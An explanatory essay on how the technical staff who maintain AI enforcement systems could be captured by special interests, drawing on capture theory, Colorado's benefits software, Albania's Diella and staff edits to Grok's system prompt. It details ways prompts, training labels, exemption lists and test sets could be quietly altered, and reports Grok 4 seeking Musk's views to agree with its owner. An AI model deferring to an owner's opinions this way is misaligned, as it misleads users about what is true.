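# Regulatory capture of the technical staff who maintain AI enforcers

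## What regulatory capture means and who maintains an AI enforcer

Regulatory capture occurs when a special interest, usually the regulated industry, gets a regulator to serve its ends. Scholars developed the idea by studying human agencies such as railway commissions and aviation boards, whose officials an industry could lobby, hire or befriend. Some governments now want AI systems to take over part of those officials' work. These systems need engineers to write their instructions, retrain them and release new versions, and anyone who wants gentler enforcement has a reason to win those engineers over. Capture theory fits their situation fairly well, with one adjustment to its measure of harm.

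Suppose a procurement authority, the public body that checks how a state awards its contracts, employs three hundred inspectors to read bids and reject any that break the rules. It replaces them with an AI system that reads every bid, rejects the clear violations and passes the doubtful ones to a small panel. A dozen engineers maintain the system. They rewrite its instructions when parliament changes the law, and in between they choose the past cases it learns from, test new versions and investigate complaints. A construction firm seeking lenient treatment now faces twelve engineers, most of them unknown to the public, instead of three hundred inspectors.

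An AI enforcer is an AI system that applies an institution's rules to cases, either deciding each case or flagging it for someone else to decide. Its maintainers are the technical staff who specify, train, test, update and monitor it, whether they work for the institution or for a vendor. The principal is the body the maintainers work on behalf of and whose rules the system applies. In this example, it is the procurement authority. The founding rules are the rules and goals the principal set the system up to apply. Here they are the procurement statute and any goals the authority set for the system at the start.

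Albania's government launched the chatbot Diella in January 2025 and made it a cabinet minister later that year, and Prime Minister Edi Rama has said it will eventually help to monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Rama promised that Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism and would make tenders "100 percent free from corruption", the Tirana Times reported. The principal is Rama, because a presidential decree gave him direct responsibility for the system. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which answers to the prime minister, developed Diella with Microsoft, as Nicole Anliker reported for the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*.

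In December 2025 AKSHI's director and her deputy were placed under house arrest. According to the Tirana Times, prosecutors suspect them of belonging to a criminal group that systematically manipulated the agency's tenders. Prosecutors also allege kickbacks, including cash in wine boxes. IntelliNews noted that by August 2026 prosecutors had indicted nobody, and that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. The government had also not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Rama presented a new centralised purchasing system in which AI will analyse risk. So nobody has shown that anyone captured Diella, but Rama's promise covered only the software, and the people who maintain it may be open to bribes.

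### Rules that could last indefinitely

A government can normally repair a fault in its procurement system. Who maintains an AI enforcer matters much more if such systems could one day keep a whole regime's rules in place permanently. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that they could. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. In their view, AGI would make it feasible to preserve detailed values without loss and to build institutions that competently pursue them for millions of years, perhaps trillions. The longest spans depend on the institution having no serious military or economic rival. *AGI and Lock-in* addresses whether this is feasible and includes little about how likely anyone is to try.

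Regimes have changed partly because rulers die, successors disagree with them and armies switch sides. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think AGI could remove all these causes. An institution's founders would store their intentions in an AI mind that could rule on cases nobody foresaw, with copies in many places and error-correcting codes to keep the data intact. An AI that learns on the job might still drift from its original goals, so for a hard decision the institution would start up a fresh copy of the original, or start up many and follow the majority. It could also reset its working systems often and have other AI systems watch the most experienced ones. They consider the storage argument solid but are less sure that the AI would stay loyal over time, because they cannot rule out every source of drift.

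Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) later restated the idea in terms of law enforcement. In its version, a dominant power gives an AGI the goal of enforcing a constitution and the means to do so, up to control of military and police robots. As the working systems learn and change, the original AGI is brought back to check them, rather as if Americans could ask Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution meant.

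Neither account mentions engineers. *AGI and Lock-in* treats dependence on human staff as a weakness that AGI removes, since an institution could then automate every task it needs to survive. In effect, the proposal assumes that by the time the rules become permanent, no human who services the enforcer can change it. That may eventually be true, but it can hardly be true at the outset, because someone has to turn the constitution into a training target, choose the tests and certify that the system is loyal. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also suggest that an institution could begin with enough stability for a few decades and add more as it learned how, so human maintainers might still matter for a long time.

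The safeguards do little against capture that happens before the maintainers store the original. Error correction preserves whatever they saved, and comparing a system with the original reveals only later changes. If an interest had influenced the maintainers before they stored the original, every later check would preserve what it had gained.

### What counts as capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture as the result or process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interest, either in the law itself or in how officials apply it. They use "industry" for convenience and allow that a trade union or another interest could do the same. The means can include money, jobs, control of information and a shared outlook, and capture can range from weak to strong.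 This definition sets a higher bar than common usage, in which people often call a regulator captured because they dislike its decisions. Carpenter and Moss complained that the dozens of claims of capture made during the financial crisis of 2007–2009 lacked solid evidence.

Suppose a newspaper alleges that builders have captured the procurement authority's AI enforcer. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the newspaper must first give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn, for instance that the public wants sound buildings at the lowest price. It must then show that the enforcer's decisions have shifted away from that interest and towards the builders' interest. Finally, it must show that the builders intended the shift and that their actions were effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

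Showing that the builders benefit is not enough to prove capture, because firms gain from many rules that also serve everyone else. Motive doesn't settle much either. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because he expected the commission enforcing it to come to share the railroads' view. Writers on regulation have quoted his letter ever since as proof of capture. But as Carpenter and Moss point out, the letter is a forecast by one observer with a stake in the matter, and it doesn't show what the commission went on to do.

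This definition may be too strict. Carpenter and Moss accept that they will miss some real cases, because they think false accusations are currently the more common mistake. Even their best American example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business, lacks sufficient proof that the airlines' own efforts caused the policy. Philip Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a critical review of their book, reads this as an admission that probably no case satisfies the definition without controversy. The strictness is still useful for the maintainers of an AI enforcer, because many software problems look like capture from outside.

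Bribery is easily confused with regulatory capture, but an agency can have corrupt staff without being captured. Investigators documented bribes and excessive gifts at the Minerals Management Service, the US agency that oversaw offshore drilling until the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010. The scholar Christopher Carrigan, whose chapter Wallach summarises, argues that the agency was not captured, because a broad public consensus favoured energy production and the agency was following its mandate when it rushed to open 5.8 million acres of the Gulf to development. By the same reasoning, an engineer who takes money to let one bid through is corrupt, but this is not capture, because the enforcer still treats every other bid as it did before.

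An honest mistake can do more damage than a bribe without being capture. Suppose an engineer mistypes a setting and the system ignores missing safety certificates for a year. Careless builders profit, but none of them arranged it. A system can also drift slowly. If it learns from its own past approvals, it may score previously approved firms as safer and safer until newcomers rarely get through, although nobody wanted that result. If builders notice either problem and press the engineers to leave it alone, there is intent and action to investigate, even though the original shift was an accident.

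Lawful amendment differs in that someone intended the change and had the authority to make it. For example, Parliament might exempt small contracts from competitive bidding, and the maintainers would update the enforcer accordingly. The builders would be pleased. Carpenter and Moss think that deregulation approved by voters is less likely to count as capture than deregulation that a regulator starts on its own. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, who contributed to their book, make a similar point about American mine safety. Inspectors who go easier on mining companies under a Republican president may be carrying out what they call "electorally sanctioned pro-business government".

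### Two benchmarks

All of this depends on what the public interest is, and Carpenter and Moss decline to choose a definition. Some people identify it with what majorities and their representatives repeatedly decide, and others would calculate it using welfare economics. Wallach warns that people can allege capture without showing why a policy harms the public. In ProMarket, Carpenter proposed that statutes passed by Congress, signed by the president and upheld by the courts against any challenge could serve as a practical substitute for the public interest. Capture then means that special interests have moved policy away from statutory intent and towards what industry wants. He added that agencies also depart from statutes for reasons unrelated to capture, and that researchers have done too little systematic study of how often industry pressure is the cause.

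A similar substitute is available for an AI enforcer. Its principal or an auditor can compare its decisions with the founding rules without any theory of the public good. In the lock-in proposal, too, an institution that reloads its original AI is testing for fidelity to the constitution, whatever the constitution requires. Following the founding rules will mostly serve the public when they are a sound statute from a working democracy, but can serve it badly when they are not.

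Suppose a tax authority's founding rules require it to freeze the bank account of any household that misstates its income by more than ten euros, even through a typing error. Every spring, thousands of families lose access to their wages. A maintainer quietly raises the threshold to five hundred euros. The change departs from the founding rules and the principal never agreed to it, but it may well serve the public interest better. It isn't capture, because no special interest influenced it.

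Now suppose an association of tax advisers had pressed her to do it because its members were tired of unpaid calls from frantic clients. An interest group would then have deliberately moved the enforcer off its founding rules, which would look like capture to the principal. Carpenter and Moss would still ask what the public lost, which may be nothing.

There is a case against the maintainer even so. Nobody elected her, few people are in a position to notice the change, and a colleague with worse motives could use the same access to help tax evaders. How much this weighs depends, I'd

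 say, on whether the regime offers any lawful way to change the rule. Where parliament would fix the threshold if someone told it about the families, she should have told it. Under a locked-in regime there may be nobody to tell. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman themselves warn that stable institutions with badly chosen, inflexible values could be an existential risk, a threat to humanity's whole future. A maintainer who bent the rules of such an institution might be doing the public a great service.

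The public can also lose when maintainers do their jobs perfectly. Suppose a builders' association drafts a clause that admits only firms with ten years of state contracts, and parliament passes it with little scrutiny. The AI enforcer then rejects every newcomer, and the public pays more for its schools. An audit against the founding rules finds no fault because the maintainers have followed them. Any capture happened in parliament, when it passed the clause.

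Carpenter and Moss's definition covers this, since it includes capture of the law itself. They note that once a statute favours industry, other forces will find it exceedingly difficult to make its administration serve the public, and that most of the economist George Stigler's classic examples were statutes of this sort. A faithful AI enforcer could make this even harder by replacing a human inspector who might have found some excuse to let a good newcomer in.

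People will also disagree about which rules serve an industry. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another contributor to the book, presents the US tobacco control act of 2009 as the result of a regulator's struggle to overcome the tobacco industry. Wallach replies that Philip Morris lobbied hard for regulation by the Food and Drug Administration in the 2000s, and that a market leader would understandably welcome rules that keep out upstart competitors. If an AI enforcer applied that act to the letter, an audit of its maintainers could confirm that they had been faithful to the act, but it would not settle the disagreement between Cuéllar and Wallach.

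A claim of capture must therefore state its benchmark. "Departure from the founding rules" describes a gap between what the principal set the enforcer up to do and what it now does, whoever caused the gap and whether or not it hurt anyone. If a special interest deliberately and repeatedly caused the gap, but the effect on the public is in doubt, the accurate phrase is "capture measured against the founding rules". "Capture" on its own keeps Carpenter and Moss's meaning, with the public interest as the benchmark. An auditor with access to the system and its records can look for a departure from the founding rules. To establish capture, someone must also find out what the special interest did and argue openly about what the public needed.

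## What maintenance staff can change in an AI enforcer

A construction firm would try to influence the procurement authority's engineers only if they controlled something it wanted. Public administration scholars described this kind of control long before modern AI. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) described how, when two Dutch agencies computerised, discretion (the freedom to decide how a general rule applies to a case) passed from the officials who met the public to the people who designed the software.

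Officials at one agency that awarded student grants once knew many applicants personally and judged them one by one. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for their own education. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, and by the early 1980s an official did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a 1986 statute set out the assessment in detail, clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person looked at an application only if the student objected.

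Traffic fines changed more abruptly, in 1990. Until then, a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver proved that a road sign had been missing. Afterwards, cameras photographed number plates, a computer issued fixed fines, and the law no longer made allowance for a missing sign.

Somebody still had to decide what the law's vaguer words meant in code. According to Bovens and Zouridis, system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts now hold this discretion. For example, the designers of the student-grant software built in a reading of the travel-expense rules that an administrative court later rejected. Their reading went into every calculation, whereas a single official's mistake would have affected only his own applicants.

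The argument applies to large agencies that handle thousands of similar cases under a legal framework. It fits best where the law has an if-then form, because laws that require an official to weigh several interests are harder to turn into algorithms. AI models that read ordinary prose can at least attempt this weighing, so today's maintainers may have discretion over judgments that the Dutch software could not make.

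### Nine hundred wrong rules in Colorado

Maintainers can unintentionally change what the public gets. The Colorado Benefits Management System helps determine who qualifies for food stamps and for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. In *Technological Due Process*, the legal scholar Danielle Citron (2008) found that programmers embedded more than nine hundred incorrect rules in the system between September 2004 and April 2007.

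One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast and cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that were not in federal or state law. Another denied it to pregnant women who were "not in an approved facility". Some rules wrongly granted benefits, such as one that gave food stamps to college students who didn't work the required twenty hours a week. In all, the system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. The error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%.

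Citron traces these rules to programmers who knew little about benefits policy and to the difficulty of putting legal language into code, not to lobbying. Federal law, for instance, limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, but with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. A programmer in a hurry might code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. A later article, *The Automated Administrative State*, concluded that programmers embedded wrong rules in benefits systems "more often by mistake or inattention than by malice or intent".

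Tennessee has had problems like Colorado's. Gizmodo's *Judge Rules $400 Million Algorithmic System Illegally Denied Thousands* reports that a federal judge there found that programming and data errors in a system built by Deloitte and other contractors had caused thousands of people to be illegally denied Medicaid and other benefits.

If programmers could withdraw health insurance from cancer patients by accident, a programmer with a motive could presumably do something similar on purpose. She would be more likely to go unnoticed if she changed one rule instead of nine hundred. Citron suspects that Colorado's invalid rules might have stayed hidden if the failure had been less catastrophic.

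This access can also move from one group to another. In Citron's account, state programmers maintained the decision tables, the part of the software that held the policy, while a private company, EDS, ran the system. Deloitte has been responsible for programming maintenance and updates since 2018, at a cost of $30–50 million a year, according to Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025). The Colorado General Assembly has set out a redesign that would replace the technology and keep the state in charge of its strategy and future development.

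### The maintenance cycle

Colorado's policy was stored in tables that a person could read with patience. An AI enforcer adds parts that learn from examples, so its maintainers can change it in more places. Institutions divide the maintenance work differently, but the procurement authority might divide it as follows.

The cycle begins with a written specification, which turns the statute into statements of what the system must do. Policy staff and lawyers usually settle it with an analyst, and the engineers who build from it also see it. A job advertisement from CDHS, Colorado's human services department, describes an analyst who turns the requirements of two benefit programmes into system requirements and deals with the vendor. Suppose the procurement statute bars firms with "serious" safety violations, and the specification defines a serious violation as one that ended in a conviction.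 Every firm that settled out of court can then bid. An omission can also change how the law is applied. Citron reports that Florida's online benefits form in 2005 had no option for relatives applying on a child's behalf and that, because there was no other way to apply, those relatives received no benefits, contrary to state law.

Staff can also change the training data, which are the past cases the system learns from, and the labels, which record the right answer for each case. Engineers normally choose the cases, while inspectors or hired annotators label them by following a guide. Hardly anyone else reads the labeled cases, because they may run to hundreds of thousands of files. If a revised guide tells annotators to mark a bid's missing list of subcontractors as a clerical error, the system will learn to let such bids through. Choosing and labeling cases could matter more as agencies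 stop writing out every rule. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, mentions a state agency which claims that its AI system for benefits "taught itself" all the state's eligibility rules. In such a system, whoever picks the examples has taken over much of the work that Colorado's programmers did in their tables.

Many systems also learn from scores, called rewards. The model makes trial decisions, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring decisions more likely. The grader can be a person, a program or another AI model. Machine-learning engineers usually set the scoring, and their managers may see only a summary.

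Changing a single number in the scoring can change which bids an AI enforcer treats as illegal. Let *p* be the probability that a bid breaks the rules, *M* the penalty for missing a violation and *F* the penalty for flagging an innocent bid. A system trained to keep its expected penalty low should flag the bid when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). With equal penalties, it flags any bid that is more likely than not to break the rules. If an engineer then doubles *F*, perhaps after complaints about false alarms, the threshold rises to two thirds, so bids with probabilities between a half and two thirds are no longer flagged.

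Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It changes the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. The engineers decide when to do it and which examples to use, while their colleagues see a new version number and some test scores. Adding a few hundred cases in which sister companies bid against each other, all labeled "acceptable", might be enough to make the system accept a common form of bid-rigging. If the authority rents its model from an AI company, that company's staff can also retrain it.

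Editing the system prompt, the standing instructions in ordinary language that the model reads before each case, is much quicker. An engineer with permission to edit it can change enforcement in minutes without retraining the model. In a careful team a second engineer reviews the edit, but the lawyers who approved the specification may never see it. Adding one sentence instructing the model to treat late documents as a minor fault when the supplier has a good record would favour established firms over newcomers.

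The threshold is the score above which the system flags a bid. The head of operations will probably set it, since it determines how many cases reach the human panel. Raising it makes enforcement more lenient for every bidder, and the panel will notice if it receives fewer cases.

An exemption list is more selective, because it lets named suppliers skip a check. There can be good reasons for this, such as another agency already auditing those firms. The compliance office might approve the names, but an engineer types them into a settings file that few other people open.

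Suppose the system receives 10,000 tenders in a year and flags 5% of them, or 500. Someone then exempts a group of suppliers who submit 1,200 of those tenders. The system had been flagging this group at the average rate, so the exemption removes 60 flags. The overall rate falls only from 5% to 4.4%, which a manager could easily put down to a quieter year, but the rate for the exempt suppliers falls from 5% to zero. Their competitors notice nothing, because the system still flags 5% of their tenders (440 of 8,800).

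The listed firms' flag rate would probably have been above average, because the firms most eager to join the list would be those the system flags most. If the system had flagged them at 10%, the list would remove 120 flags, and the overall rate would still be 3.8%.

Before a new version goes live, the engineers test it, typically on past cases with known answers. They choose the cases and the pass mark, and a manager signs off on the score. If they remove forty bid-rigging cases from the test set, a version that misses bid-rigging can pass, even though the removal itself changes no decision.

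Once the system is live, an operations team monitors it, choosing which totals appear on a dashboard and which sample of decisions a person rechecks. Senior managers look at the dashboard but seldom at the sample. If the team samples only rejected bids, it will find and correct wrongful rejections but miss wrongful approvals.

Appeals are also less likely to expose lenient errors, because a firm that wins a contract improperly has no reason to complain. Legal staff usually decide each appeal, and the bidder sees the outcome, but the maintainers have a say in whether and when a successful appeal leads to a repair for everyone. In Colorado, newspapers reported in May 2005 that the software was wrongly cutting off women with breast or cervical cancer, but the error wasn't corrected until March 2007. Citron blames administrators as well as programmers for delays of this kind. Meanwhile, caseworkers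 entered fictitious data to get around the system's errors. A maintainer who wanted to preserve a lenient rule might only have to keep its repair at the bottom of the list.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

Elon Musk's company xAI has given unusually public accounts of staff changing its live chatbot Grok, which answers questions on the social network X. Grok is not an AI enforcer, because it applies no institution's rules, but its engineers steer it with a system prompt, as an enforcer's staff do.

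In February 2025, users found a new line in Grok's prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said an employee had added it without asking anyone, thinking it would help (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk wasn't involved. Users could see the line because xAI made its prompts public. Babuschkin said the company reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out, but he didn't say how long the line had been there. Euronews (2025) confirmed that it was gone.

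The second change dates from 14 May 2025, when Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about unrelated things, such as business software. xAI's statement, quoted in full in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, says an "unauthorized modification" was made to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it bypassed the company's code review. Newsday (2025) attributed it to an xAI employee.

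The replies stopped within a few hours and someone deleted many of them, but xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The company then promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, add checks on prompt edits and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. It did not name the employee or disclose the exact wording of the change.

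According to xAI, one person could redirect a system with a huge audience, by skipping a review in one case and by not asking for one in the other. Users caught the February change because xAI let them view the prompt, and the May change because Grok posts its answers in public. A similar change could last longer at a procurement authority, which might keep its prompt private and approve bids out of public view.

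In July 2025 an ordinary update to Grok caused worse trouble. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported xAI's explanation that a change to "an upstream code path", at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, had accidentally restored a set of discarded instructions. Grok posted antisemitic tropes, and the update stayed live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. xAI traced the behaviour to three lines instructing Grok not to worry about offending the politically correct, to match the tone of a post, and to reply like a human, according to a passage of its account reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025).

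Willison noticed that the line about political correctness was missing from xAI's published prompt history. The company was updating its public copy by hand, so anyone who relied on it would have missed one of the instructions that caused the damage.

Musk has also ordered changes openly. WBUR (2025) reported that when Grok gave misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI updated its public instructions for Grok (Czopek, 2025). *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that the new text included an instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased.

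The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how the New York Times measured the effect by asking Grok 41 political questions under successive versions of the system prompt. By 11 July the updates had moved more than half the answers to the right, particularly on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to the excerpt in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A maintainer can evidently shift a model's answers with a few sentences, though not always in the intended direction.

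Maintainers are not the source of every odd answer. In July 2025 xAI found that Grok 4, when users asked what it thought, would infer that it should agree with the company or its owner and search for Musk's posts. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported that engineers responded by editing the prompt. The access that makes tampering possible also allows repairs. When Grok falsely accused Musk in August 2026, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) attributed the error to prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in the text that a model reads, without needing help from staff.

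None of this amounts to regulatory capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. Grok regulates nobody, and xAI mentioned no outside interest in its accounts of the February and May changes. But xAI has a reputation to protect, and without a name or a motive for the May change, outsiders can't rule much out. The February instruction plainly favoured Musk, and he had promoted claims like those Grok repeated in May. But he owns xAI, so he is closer to the principal than to an outside interest, and the edits he orders resemble a lawful amendment. If an engineer at the procurement authority added a line telling its system to ignore complaints about one construction firm, an investigator would have to find out whether the firm had asked for it.

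## Which interests would seek influence over the maintainers

The firms that an AI enforcer inspects have an obvious reason to seek influence over the engineers who maintain it, because they benefit if it becomes more lenient. Their competitors, politicians, campaigners, foreign governments and the company that supplies the model also have reasons to do so. Economists have a theory of who tries to influence regulation and who succeeds. It is useful for identifying the interested groups, but weaker at explaining why an engineer would cooperate.

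### What industries want from the state

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, and officials design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit. Many economists in the 1960s had assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public. Stigler's explanation starts from the state's power to coerce. Only the state can tax people or forbid them to trade, so an industry that steers this power can earn profits the market would never give it. An AI enforcer exercises a small part of the same power, so a builder whose bid it rejects can't take the bid to a competing state.

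Stigler listed four benefits that an industry might seek from the state. One is cash, such as the $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies that US airlines had received by 1968, whether or not they carried mail. Another is control over the entry of rivals. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. An industry may also want the state to suppress substitutes for its product and encourage goods that people buy with it. Butter producers, for example, would like less margarine and more bread. The last is help with price-fixing, because firms in a crowded industry struggle to stop one another from undercutting.

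A cash subsidy is less attractive to an industry than it looks, because new firms enter to share it. Stigler used this to explain why American oil companies preferred import quotas, which cost the public $5 billion or more a year, to a cash subsidy of half that size. Existing refiners would have had to share the subsidy with every new refinery.

Maintainers can affect which firms enter a market, though they can't grant subsidies or set tariffs. A system that scores every unfamiliar firm as risky keeps newcomers out about as well as a licensing board does. Maintainers could also affect competition from substitute products, for instance if concrete producers persuaded them to have the system treat timber buildings as a safety risk.

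Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railways. The railways' hand was sometimes obvious. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. For the country as a whole he used a regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome varies with several factors at once. His equation for four-wheel trucks, with weights in thousands of pounds, was:

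weight limit = 12.28 + 0.0336 × farm trucks + 0.0287 × rail haul + 0.2641 × good roads

"Farm trucks" is the number of trucks per 1,000 agricultural workers, "rail haul" is the average distance in miles that the state's railways carried freight, and "good roads" is the percentage of highways with a high-quality surface. Stigler expected all three to raise the weight limit, because farmers with trucks would demand a higher one, railways faced less competition from trucks on long hauls, and good roads could bear heavier trucks. All three coefficients were positive. An extra 100 miles of average rail haul was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher.

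The three factors accounted for half of the variation between states in the four-wheel limits, but only a quarter in the six-wheel limits. Stigler called all three factors statistically significant. In the six-wheel equation, however, the figure for roads has a *t*-value of 1.15, and researchers usually want about 2 before they rule out chance.

The regression shows that the limits followed the interests of farmers and railways, but not that either group obtained them. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, give an innocent explanation that they credit to Carpenter. Long rail hauls may be a sign of a thinly populated state, where a heavy truck endangers fewer people, so a legislature that cared only about the public might have set the same limits. An auditor who found an AI enforcer more lenient with large contractors would face the same difficulty,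 since large contractors might also make fewer mistakes.

### Twelve contractors and 2.8 million residents

Stigler still had to explain why voters put up with regulation that costs them money. Part of the answer came from the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 theory of group behaviour. Olson (2008) explains in *collective action* that people who share an interest often fail to act on it, because each of them will enjoy the result whether or not they helped achieve it. A firm that lobbies alone gets a tenth of the benefit if ten identical firms stand to gain, but someone who acts alone for a group of a million gets only a millionth.

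Suppose lax enforcement lets twelve contractors overcharge a country by €60 million a year in total. Each contractor gains €5 million, while each of the country's 2.8 million residents loses about €21. If getting the enforcement relaxed costs €2 million, any one contractor would profit even if it paid the whole sum. If it costs €8 million, none would pay alone, but twelve directors can meet and agree to pay about €670,000 each. A resident who spends a Saturday reading tender records has probably given up more than €21 worth of her time, and she is very unlikely to change anything.

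The contractors needn't share the cost equally. Olson noted that the member with the most at stake will often act alone while the rest benefit without contributing, which he called the "exploitation of the great by the small". Large groups can also organise if they have what he called selective incentives, rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member contributes. Medical associations, for example, offer their members journals and referrals, but nobody has found an equivalent for people who each overpay slightly for their schools.

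Residents aren't the only losers. The firms that would have won the contracts may be few and angry, and by Olson's logic they can organise as easily as the twelve. Stigler found a hint of this in occupational licensing, which keeps newcomers out of a trade. Vets, unusually, have a well-defined set of customers, livestock farmers. States with a lot of livestock relative to their rural population licensed vets later than others. Capture should therefore be easiest where all the losers are scattered.

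An AI enforcer may also change who finds it worthwhile to seek influence. A favourable statute helps a whole industry, so each firm is tempted to let the others pay for the lobbying. An exemption list can name a single supplier, which then keeps the entire gain and doesn't need other firms to join it. Stigler thought the smallest industries were effectively shut out of politics because the cost of obtaining a law does not fall in proportion to an industry's size. Winning over one engineer could be far cheaper, so a firm too small to lobby parliament might still try to influence the maintainers.

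### Why industries rarely get everything

The economist Sam Peltzman thought Stigler had overstated how completely the industry wins. In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), he described an official who wants political support from consumers as well as producers. He wrote the official's support as *M*(*p*, π), which falls as the price consumers pay, *p*, rises and grows as the industry's profit, π, rises. The official raises the price until the support gained from a little more profit equals the support lost through a slightly higher price.

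The industry doesn't get the price that maximises its profit. A small cut from that price costs the firms almost nothing, but consumers welcome it. The official therefore gains by making the cut, and sets a price between the competitive price and the monopoly price.

The same reasoning works for leniency. Let *x* be the contractors' yearly gain in millions of euros, up to a maximum of 100. Suppose their gratitude gains a minister 12*x* points of support, while public resentment, which grows faster as the sums get larger, loses the minister *x*²/10 points. The minister then does best at *x* = 60, well short of what the contractors want. If a newspaper makes residents twice as angry, so that resentment loses the minister *x*²/5 points, the minister does best at 30. These numbers are invented to illustrate how much depends on people noticing. If the leniency were in a settings file and nobody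 resented it, the minister would do best at 100.

### The firms under inspection and their rivals

A contractor that the procurement system often flags wants fewer flags. Its most obvious targets are the threshold, the exemption list, the labels on past cases and the penalty for false alarms. A contractor with something particular to hide might care more about the test set. Carpenter and Moss call capture that weakens enforcement "corrosive capture".

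An established firm may prefer strict enforcement if it falls on others. It would be interested in the system's specification and training data. It might propose, for example, that the system treat a bidder without five years of audited accounts as a financial risk. This request would be hard to refuse because it sounds prudent. Like the Texas truck limit, it would burden competitors without naming them.

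One firm can want both lenient checks for itself and tough checks for its rivals. Stigler's point about cash and quotas suggests that a large contractor would gain more from an exemption for "trusted suppliers", combined with tough checks on the rest, than from a higher threshold. Like a cash subsidy, a higher threshold would benefit every bidder, including newcomers. If so, an auditor who watches only for a general loosening of enforcement could miss the form of capture that incumbents like best.

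### Governments and the "woke AI" order

Rulers can change an AI enforcer more easily than private firms can, since the principal may answer to them. A president might want the system to treat his donors leniently and his critics harshly, or a public chatbot to describe his policies favorably. A faction within the government might seek the same changes without the president's knowledge. Editing the system prompt would be quickest, but retraining would be harder for a successor to detect and undo.

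The clearest public example of a government trying to influence these steps involves chatbots and similar tools, not enforcers. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order President Trump signed in July 2025, limits federal agencies to large language models (AI models that generate text) whose developers follow two principles. The models must be truthful and neutral, without favouring "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). If an agency ends a contract because the vendor failed to comply and didn't fix the problem in time, the vendor must pay the cost of removing the model.

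The White House Office of Management and Budget followed with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo parts of which follow the maintenance cycle. Agencies that want extra assurance may ask a vendor about its system prompts, training, the outputs its filters block, and the results of its bias tests, including paired prompts on political topics. They may also ask what fine-tuning or filters any reseller added. The memo advises agencies to avoid demanding the model's weights. The Energy Department put the memo into effect in May 2026 with *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026). A critique published by Lawfare objected that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and is too lenient on existing contracts.

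Industry then pushed back. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, published a draft contract clause that repeated the order's words about diversity. According to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft dropped those words but kept the "unbiased AI principles". The GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that the software company Palantir asked the GSA to withdraw the rule and called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for other companies' models. A contractors' coalition said its members could not generally guarantee that a model was neutral.

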